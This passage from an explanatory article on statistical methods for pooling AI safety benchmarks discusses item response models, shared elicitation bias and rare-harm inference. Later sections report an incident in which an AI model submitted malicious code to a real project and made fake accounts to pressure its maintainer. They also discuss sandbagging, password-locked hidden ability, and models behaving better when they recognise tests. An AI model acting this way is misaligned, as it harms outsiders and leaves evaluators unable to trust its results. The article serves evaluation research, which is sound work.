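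Response records can also help an analyst check whether two laboratories tested the same system. The researchers collected new responses from 16 model listings and matched them to stored ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models, and two other listings seemed to be the same model under different names. One model's TruthfulQA verdicts differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The researchers expected a 2.0% difference from resampling, so they concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. But the median model's verdicts differed on 25% of TruthfulQA items between repeated collections, so this benchmark is a poor choice for detecting changes.

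### Why another analysis found two dimensions

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted a multidimensional item response model to the responses of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. The table shows how some benchmark scores correlate with each dimension. The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, so the signs of the safety correlations are reversed here to make higher values on that dimension mean safer.

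| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge, reversed) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

WMDP counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as a good result, so models with better reasoning score worse on it. It measures a capability, while HarmBench mostly measures a propensity, so the separation between them supports keeping capabilities and propensities apart in a meta-analysis. HarmBench's copyright items were much less aligned with safety than its other items, which fits the findings of Stewart and colleagues' audit.

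The two analyses are compatible, because a factor can appear only if the benchmarks measure it. Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks but neither of the two behind the truthfulness factor, and the other study had no reasoning benchmarks. The mix of benchmarks also determines how much variance each factor explains. Suppose four benchmarks measure refusal perfectly, four measure truthfulness perfectly, and the two attributes are unrelated. Each factor then explains half the variance. Adding eight more refusal benchmarks would raise refusal's share to 75% without any change in the models.

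The choice of models also affects what the factors measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor models applied to AI often measure model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so in a sample of mixed sizes the first factor mostly separates large models from small ones. Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities and these in turn influence scores, which also contain measurement error. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this model fitted better than an ordinary factor model after adjusting for complexity. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than observational scaling laws, which make predictions from a few numbers that summarize a model's other benchmark scores.

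Ai2's method predicted individual held-out responses correctly 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's benchmark average. But the simple average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly held-out items. The extra detail in individual responses is therefore more useful for understanding a benchmark than for deciding which model did best on it.

### Joining whole benchmarks

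Item-level responses are often unavailable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to average scores:

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about 19% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, so the method depends on overlap. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

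The scale is set so that WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language puzzles, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which implies WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, the models would score about 6% and 33%. The gap between them is 10 percentage points on the first test and 27 on the second, but 1.05 on the common scale. Putting results on such a scale before pooling removes differences that come only from test difficulty.

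However, average scores contain less information than individual responses. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method would give a benchmark twice the weight if someone split it into two similar halves. A single number also misses specialization, such as Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

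A single scale is a reasonable approximation for general capability, where scores on most benchmarks rise together. It would work badly for the eight safety benchmarks, where OR-Bench-Hard scores fall as HarmBench scores rise and truthfulness scores are unrelated to either.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Hierarchical models treat responses as grouped within items, items within benchmarks, and benchmarks within domains. They estimate variation at each level and partially pool the results, as in the analysis of the five biology tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting these models.

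In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. The average over all items is 78% because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues consider this estimate more sensible, but it has a different estimand, which gives coding and reasoning equal weight.

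These models also suit tests of AI agents, where tasks are expensive and results often extreme. On GAIA, a set of 165 agent tasks, AI models usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. An ordinary binomial model predicts more tasks with mixed results, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution.

They suggest calling two models equivalent if one model's credible interval lies inside the other's, which could mislead evaluators. Suppose one model passes 500 of 1,000 items and another passes 4 of 10. The intervals are about 47% to 53% and 17% to 69%, so the models would count as equivalent even though hardly anything is known about the second. A better test would be to set a range of negligible differences and check whether the credible interval for the difference between the models lies within it.

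Priors can also determine the conclusion. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two simulated models on three tasks. Model B is truly better only on the smallest task, where it gets 115 of 200 items right and model A gets 100. Their scores on the other two are equal. A standard bootstrap interval for the average difference includes zero, while the Bayesian interval correctly favours B. But the priors assumed an accuracy of about 52.5% for B and 50% for A. With the 50% prior for both models, the Bayesian interval would also include zero, running from about −0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

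In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which recommends making the statistical model explicit. NIST's summary of the guidance, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar items. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalizing to new items adds uncertainty.

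The guidance demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which include simple item response models, on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but required more assumptions. In the same analysis, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. Adjusting published scores using such labels could therefore make the comparison worse.

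Evaluators can also use hierarchical models to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that ends testing once the estimates are precise enough and doesn't need items of known difficulty. In nine tests, it cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. It has a safeguard against stopping too early when success is rare, but none of the nine tests had a success rate low enough to trigger it.

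### What response-level models still assume

Response-level models don't remove judge errors, because the responses they analyze are the judge's verdicts. If a judge flags 10% of harmless responses at random, even a perfectly safe AI model will pass only 90% of items. The two-parameter model doesn't include a maximum pass probability, so some of these errors will distort its estimates of difficulty or discrimination. Adding a minimum or maximum can help. HarmBench was the only one of the eight safety benchmarks where adding a minimum improved the fit according to one standard criterion, and the researchers suggest a lenient judge may be why.

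However, the models can reveal bad items, such as questions with wrong answer keys, which corrections to average scores can't find. Land and Bikel looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to give the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key, according to another language model that combined several models' judgments.

Most item response models assume that responses are independent once θ is known. Hardy and colleagues found evidence against this on the Open LLM Leaderboard. If ten items are slight rewordings of one request, they may provide little more information than one. Treating them as independent could make the standard error of θ about three times too small.

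Items also have to work the same way for models from different developers. The HarmBench audit tested this by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Links between studies are especially vulnerable to items that work differently across developers, since a link may depend on only a few shared items.

Item parameters also go out of date. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the parameters describe the models tested, not intrinsic properties of the items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* likewise says that future models will need their own calibration. Even within one set of models, the estimates can be unstable. When the researchers estimated AdvBench's item parameters from half the models, the 25 most discriminating items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. All the models in Ai2's analysis date from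 March 2025 or earlier, so its list of the most informative questions may already be a poor guide for current models.

Where several laboratories have released their responses, an analyst can combine item response theory with a random-effects meta-analysis:

log-odds of a pass = a(θ − b) + judge effect + laboratory effect.

The variance of the laboratory effect plays the role of τ² but excludes differences that come only from the choice of items or judge, so it better measures how much the laboratories' other practices matter. The analyst can separate these effects only if laboratories test some of the same models on the same items, and if some laboratories share a judge while others use different ones.

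Individual responses, where they exist, are a better basis for pooling safety benchmarks than corrected published averages. Analysts still need the classical corrections for older studies that kept only a score, and for correlations between benchmark scores and incidents after release when only the published correlation remains.

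## Systematic errors and rare harms

An error that every study shares adds no variation between results, so neither reliability nor τ² can reveal it. If the error comes from a judge, people can catch it by labelling a sample of responses, but labelling won't reveal an ability that a model never showed.

### Ten studies that all fall short

Suppose a model can complete 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark when a skilled team gives it good tools, plenty of time and well-tested prompts. Ten laboratories each test it on 400 tasks with a basic setup that lowers its score by 15 percentage points. Each laboratory will find a rate near 45%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 50%. Pooling all ten results narrows the interval to about 43% to 47%, and the 60% rate is 19 standard errors from the centre of that interval.

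The usual checks would not detect this systematic error. The laboratories' results differ only by chance, so I² would probably be low. If the basic setup lowers every model's score by 15 points, the models' ranking and the spread of their scores stay the same, so the benchmark's reliability could still be 0.99.

Write b for the shared error, v for the sampling variance of one study and k for the number of studies. Then

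mean squared error of the average = b² + (τ² + v)/k.

More studies reduce only the second part. In the example, going from one study to ten lowers the typical error from 15.2 points to 15.0.

Meta-regression could estimate the 15 points if some laboratories had used a stronger setup, but not if all ten used the basic one. A single laboratory that ran the same tasks with both setups would help more than ten more studies using the basic one.

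### Why evaluators tend to underestimate capability

Averaging partly cancels independent errors. It mostly doesn't cancel errors in elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's ability, because too little elicitation makes a model look less able than it is and rarely more able. The theoretical paper *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) assumes that extra elicitation can only add to what a test distinguishes. This is a little too strong in practice, since a clumsy prompt can make a model perform worse. Some errors also overstate ability, as when a model has trained on the test items.

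A whole literature can be biased in one direction. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model of the time on Epoch AI's capability index. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The direction of the gap is better established than its size, because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

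Testing an older model is fine in itself, but the result misleads readers who take it as a finding about AI in general. About half of the abstracts encouraged that reading. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a better model.

Evaluation settings also affect results, but only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Small losses from several settings can compound. If each of nine settings independently reduces a model's remaining ability by 5%, 63% of the original ability is left, and with reductions of 10%, 39% is left.

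Evaluators who reach models through the same company's servers can share another error, because the provider may silently filter requests or answers. *FUSE* measured how often this happened. The rates ranged from 0% to 78.6% across its models and correlated at 0.935 with the models' defense scores. A filter protects people from misuse of that service, but the resulting score doesn't measure what the model would do for someone who had its weights and could run it without the filter.

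### Models that recognise tests

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, violates the assumption that error is random. If T in the equation X = T + E is a model's real ability, sandbagging makes E negative. The most capable models also have the most ability to conceal, so E depends on T.

For example, three models might be able to complete 30%, 50% and 80% of a set of tasks, but the strongest deliberately aims for only 50%. They score 30%, 50% and 50%, and would score nearly the same on a second test, so reliability looks excellent. In classical test theory, 50% is the third model's true score, but it describes only how the model behaves when tested. Person-fit tests would usually miss a model that holds back evenly on every item.

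Fine-tuning can sometimes expose hidden ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Because fine-tuning changes the model, it can reveal things that no behavioural test of the unchanged model could. But outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a company's best model, and pooling more ordinary tests doesn't make up for that.

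### A fall in attacks with two explanations

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test causes the same problem for measures of propensity. The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking exercise with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of the 43 runs.

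*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute replayed the incident. The institute gave each model a summary of the work up to the attack and simulated everything that followed. Some summaries contained up to 16 added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 pieces. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 didn't continue it in any of its 225 runs.

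The researchers also wrote 100 new scenarios of the same kind and ran each one several times.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

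The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they were also much more likely to reason that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Better training may have made the newer models less prone to attack, or they may have attacked less because they recognised the test.

A simple formula shows why more data can't settle this. If a is the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, then

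observed rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

A hypothetical older model never suspects a test and attacks in 60% of runs, while a newer one attacks in about 1%. The newer model may also never suspect a test and attack in only 1% of runs. Or it may suspect a test in 98% of runs, never attack in those, and attack in 60% of the rest, which gives 1.2% overall. In real use, where it had no reason to suspect a test, the newer model would attack in 1% of cases under the first explanation and 60% under the second. Pooling a hundred studies would give a very precise estimate of about 1% under either explanation.

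Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the cause. There is some evidence for better training, because when the newer Claude models held back, they mostly described the attack in their reasoning as harmful or outside the task. But stated reasons are weak evidence, since six of the seven models in the main replay comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

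An analyst could try to keep only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test. This would miss suspicions that the model didn't write down. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one 45% of the time. (The question may itself have prompted some of those answers.)

More realistic tests help up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models acting as coding assistants for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed cases. The AI Security Institute reports that its software for simulating such assistants substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. But in an evaluation that included Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, the institute found that every model could reliably tell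 the test scenarios from real use when prompted to.

Awareness can also bias a result upward. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that takes its situation to be fake may attack more freely than it otherwise would. An analyst correcting for awareness would therefore need to know what kind it was as well as how much there was.

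The two zeros in the table have different meanings. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because the model ran out of context (the amount of text it can process at once) in 153 of its 200 runs.

### Averages and maxima

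Some safety decisions depend on whether a model has a dangerous capability at all, and for these an average of results is the wrong summary. If ten teams each make 20 attempts to get a model to carry out a difficult attack, nine might fail every time while the tenth, which has built better tools, succeeds 8 times. The average success rate would be 4%, but anyone with the tenth team's tools could get the model to carry out the attack 40% of the time. The other nine teams' failures mostly show that their setups weren't good enough.

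The demonstration has to be sound, meaning that someone has checked the output and repeated the result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the weight of a demonstration as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the model is capable divided by its probability if the model isn't. If a procedure has a false-positive probability of ε, a reproduced success has a ratio of 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, the odds that the model is capable rise a hundredfold. But if 100 teams each ran such a procedure on an incapable model, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false success. Relying on the highest of many results without repeating it is therefore risky, especially as the highest rate is usually partly due to luck.

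A propensity is a frequency under stated conditions, so an average suits it better. One harmful response shows that the behaviour is possible, but a company planning for a million requests also needs to know whether to expect 500 harmful responses or 1,000. It can estimate this from an average if the test requests resemble the real ones and the model responds to both in the same way. The average should also be for a single model, since the mean attack rate across the eight models in the table, about 14%, doesn't describe any of them.

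### What a clean result is worth

Tests for rare harms often find nothing. Kaur works out how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.001 or 0.0005, and a test of 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, finds no harmful responses. The probability of that result is

- 0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594 if the rate is 0.001
- 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 0.771 if the rate is 0.0005.

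The likelihood ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% probability.

The probabilities of independent results multiply, so ten clean results of this size lower the probability of the higher rate to 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. No single test in the pool could have lowered it that far.

The benefit shrinks quickly for rarer harms. If the higher rate is p and the lower rate is rp, the ratio for n clean prompts is

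[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

The formula depends on the sample size and the harm rate only through their product, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts. The last column of the table gives the results for prompts that come in families of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. Kaur calculates that this reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal one. Using the effective sample size in the formula is an approximation.

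| Harm rates compared | One clean result | Ten independent clean results | Ten clean results with similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Dependence between laboratories can be even worse. If all ten used the same 520 prompts on a model that always gives the same answers, their ten results would amount to one, and the ratio would stay at 0.77.

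Distinguishing a harm rate from half that rate is demanding. Comparing a rate of 0.001 with zero instead would lower the ratio for ten clean results from 0.07 to 0.0055, but doubling the number of prompts would lower it about as much. For a harm rate of 0.0001, the ratio is 0.59 even when the comparison is with zero.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 0.000014. Rescoring or aggregating the same verdicts can't raise the ceiling. A stricter judge that also counts borderline responses could make the event common enough to study, but the test would then measure the rate of a different event.

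The number of prompts needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator might consider it 100 times worse to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. Starting from even odds, the regulator would need a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%, or 2, 18 and 178 independent clean tests of 520 prompts each.

When the rates being compared are 0.001 and 0.0005, one harmful response in the pool doubles the ratio for ten tests from 0.07 to 0.15, which still favours the lower rate. But if someone can reproduce that response, it may be enough to show that the model is capable of the harm. Kaur warns against comparing these two kinds of evidence directly, because the first concerns how often the harm occurs and the second whether it can occur at all.

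### What clean results leave out

A test that finds no harms gives an upper bound on the harm rate, however rare the harm. Zero harms in 520 independent prompts give a 95% bound of 0.57%, and ten such results pooled give 0.058%. Opus 5.5's zero attacks in 300 runs would give a bound of 1.0% if the runs were independent. But the runs covered 100 scenarios three times each, so if repeats of a scenario always turned out alike, the bound would be 3.0%.

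Published reports often leave out what an analyst needs to calculate this. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. There, four of 328 prompts produced a response that counted as harmful, but the developer sampled five responses to each prompt. An analyst can't work out from the report what share of all 1,640 responses were harmful, a figure closer to what users would encounter.

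The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure of text similarity, the benchmarks' prompts scored about 0.18 with each other and about 0.06 with the real requests. Pooling the two benchmarks therefore adds prompts from much the same narrow range. The real requests came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

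### More discriminating tests

Better tests can help much more than larger ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure finds harm in a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). For an expert red-teaming campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.11. Matching it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if the dangerous model's harm rate were 0.001 and the acceptable model's were 0.0005. Two such campaigns, both clean, have a combined ratio of 0.012. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real campaigns.

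A high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a clean result informative. If the campaign finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and also in 90% of acceptable ones, a clean result doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. They must also count a campaign as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

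Sandbagging limits these tests too. Suppose there is a probability s that a dangerous model recognises tests and hides the harm in every one of them, and suppose that acceptable models never produce it. The ratio for k clean campaigns is then

s + (1 − s)(1 − q₁)ᵏ.

With s = 0.2 and q₁ = 0.9, one clean campaign gives 0.28, two give 0.21, and three or more give about 0.20. The odds can't fall by more than a factor of five, however many laboratories contribute. Kaur makes the same point more generally. If a single strategy determines how the model behaves in every test, extra tests can't provide more information than that strategy allows. To get below 0.20, evaluators have to reduce s, with tests that are harder to recognise or methods that don't rely on the model's behaviour.

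Pooling remains useful for harms that are common enough to count. One clean result from 520 prompts lowers the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% to 0.07 of what they were. Comparing two models is harder. Kaur estimates that a test of this size has a 23% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a harm rate of 0.5% and one with a rate of 1%. An 80% chance requires about 3,700 prompts per model, more than any of the eight test suites in Kaur's review contains. Eight independent tests of 520 prompts would be enough if they all estimate the same quantity.
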